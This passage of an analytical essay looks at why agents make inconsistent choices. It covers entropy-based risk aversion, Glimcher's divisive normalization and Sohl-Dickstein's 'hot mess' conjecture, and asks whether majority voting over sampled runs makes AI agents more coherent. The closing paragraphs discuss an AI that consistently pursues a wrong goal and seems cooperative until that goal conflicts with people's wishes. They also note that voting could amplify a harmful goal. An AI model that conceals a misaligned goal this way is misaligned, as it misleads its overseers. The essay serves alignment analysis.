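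Juechems and colleagues tested their account on 200 people. About half played out the gambles they chose, and the rest received the average payout, which removed the risk. The group without risk compressed both prizes and probabilities, as the model predicted for people who simply want the most money. But the experiments varied only the gambles and the way people were paid, not how noisy people's decisions were, so only the simulations support the prediction that distortion fades as precision improves.

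For the group that faced risk, the researchers assumed that people also want to avoid uncertainty. They reduced the value of a gamble to

$$x\,p\,(1-H)$$

where H is the entropy of its outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Under this formula a 50% chance counts as only about 15%, even when there is no noise. Cheap precision wouldn't remove that distortion, and it shouldn't, because it reflects what the person wants.

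Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, builds a wider theory around the resources that precision requires. He estimates that a brain with ten times the precision and capacity would need an extra 3,600 kilocalories a day, on top of the roughly 2,000 a person eats now. Evolution should therefore stop improving precision once better choices are no longer worth the extra food. If precision took less energy, the best amount of inconsistency would fall. Glimcher draws the same conclusion for human policy, saying that to eliminate irrationality we must reduce either the resources precision requires or the need for it.

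He separates random inconsistency from the structured kind, which depends on context, and argues that much of the structured kind comes from how neurons fit values into a limited range. In a process called divisive normalization, a neuron's response to option i depends on the value V of every option on offer:

$$R_i=\frac{V_i^{\alpha}}{M+\sum_j \omega_j V_j^{\alpha}}$$

M reflects the values the person has come to expect, α sets the shape of the response, and ω is the weight of each option. Suppose M is 10, and α and every ω are 1. Options worth 30 and 25 then produce responses of 0.46 and 0.38. Adding a third option worth 20 lowers them to 0.35 and 0.29. The gap between the two best options shrinks, so noise causes more mistakes. But the denominator is the same for every option, so their order doesn't change, and averaging enough runs would recover it. In this basic version, averaging would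 remove most of the apparently structured errors along with the noise.

Like the effect of w, other context effects would remain after voting. Glimcher acknowledges that the basic equation can't explain why context sometimes reverses a preference outright, and that versions which process each attribute separately can. Such a reversal would appear in the average response, so voting wouldn't remove it.

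The expected value M can cause a similar problem. In one experiment that Glimcher describes, people who had spent a while bidding on snacks they valued little then bid about 10% more for snacks in general, until the effect wore off. If an agent's valuations shift like this during a conversation, every sample from that conversation will share the shift, so more votes would not remove it, though starting a new conversation could.

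### Do smarter agents become less coherent?

All these accounts suggest that agents should become more consistent as computation gets cheaper. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) conjectured the opposite in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He reasoned that pursuing only one well-defined goal is a severe constraint, which should be harder for more complex systems to satisfy.

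Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a small survey. Five researchers ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed set of goals explained their behaviour. Within each category, the more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein calls the results suggestive. He notes that the raters often disagreed about coherence, and that people may see a more intelligent creature as incoherent because they don't understand what it is trying to do. Hägele and colleagues later found mixed results on how model size relates to coherence, and Graham and colleagues dispute what those results mean.

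In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein also restates the conjecture in terms of bias and variance, saying that a superintelligent AI's unwanted actions will mostly be caused by variance. Voting answers this version well wherever the agent can sample its actions before taking them. A more capable agent might be noisier on each run and still act more consistently, because it can run more times before each choice. Sohl-Dickstein allows for something similar when he says that sufficiently intelligent entities might use their intelligence to make themselves more coherent. He also speculates that organisations may act more coherently than individuals because they have rules for making decisions, and that AI developers might therefore do better to combine many models than to make each one more powerful.

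Voting answers the broader conjecture less well, because that conjecture also covers goals that change over time and actions that undermine each other. An agent that votes at every step follows whichever goal is most common at that step, which may differ from the goal it followed an hour earlier. Its majority choices can also form a cycle.

Greater coherence isn't always safer. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a rock is extremely coherent by the definition Hägele and colleagues use. Sohl-Dickstein considers consistent pursuit of the wrong goal more dangerous than erratic behaviour. One of his reasons is that an erratic agent reveals its faults early, while a consistent one may seem cooperative until its goal conflicts with what people want. If an agent pursued a harmful goal on 60% of its runs, a majority vote over 101 runs would raise that to 98%.
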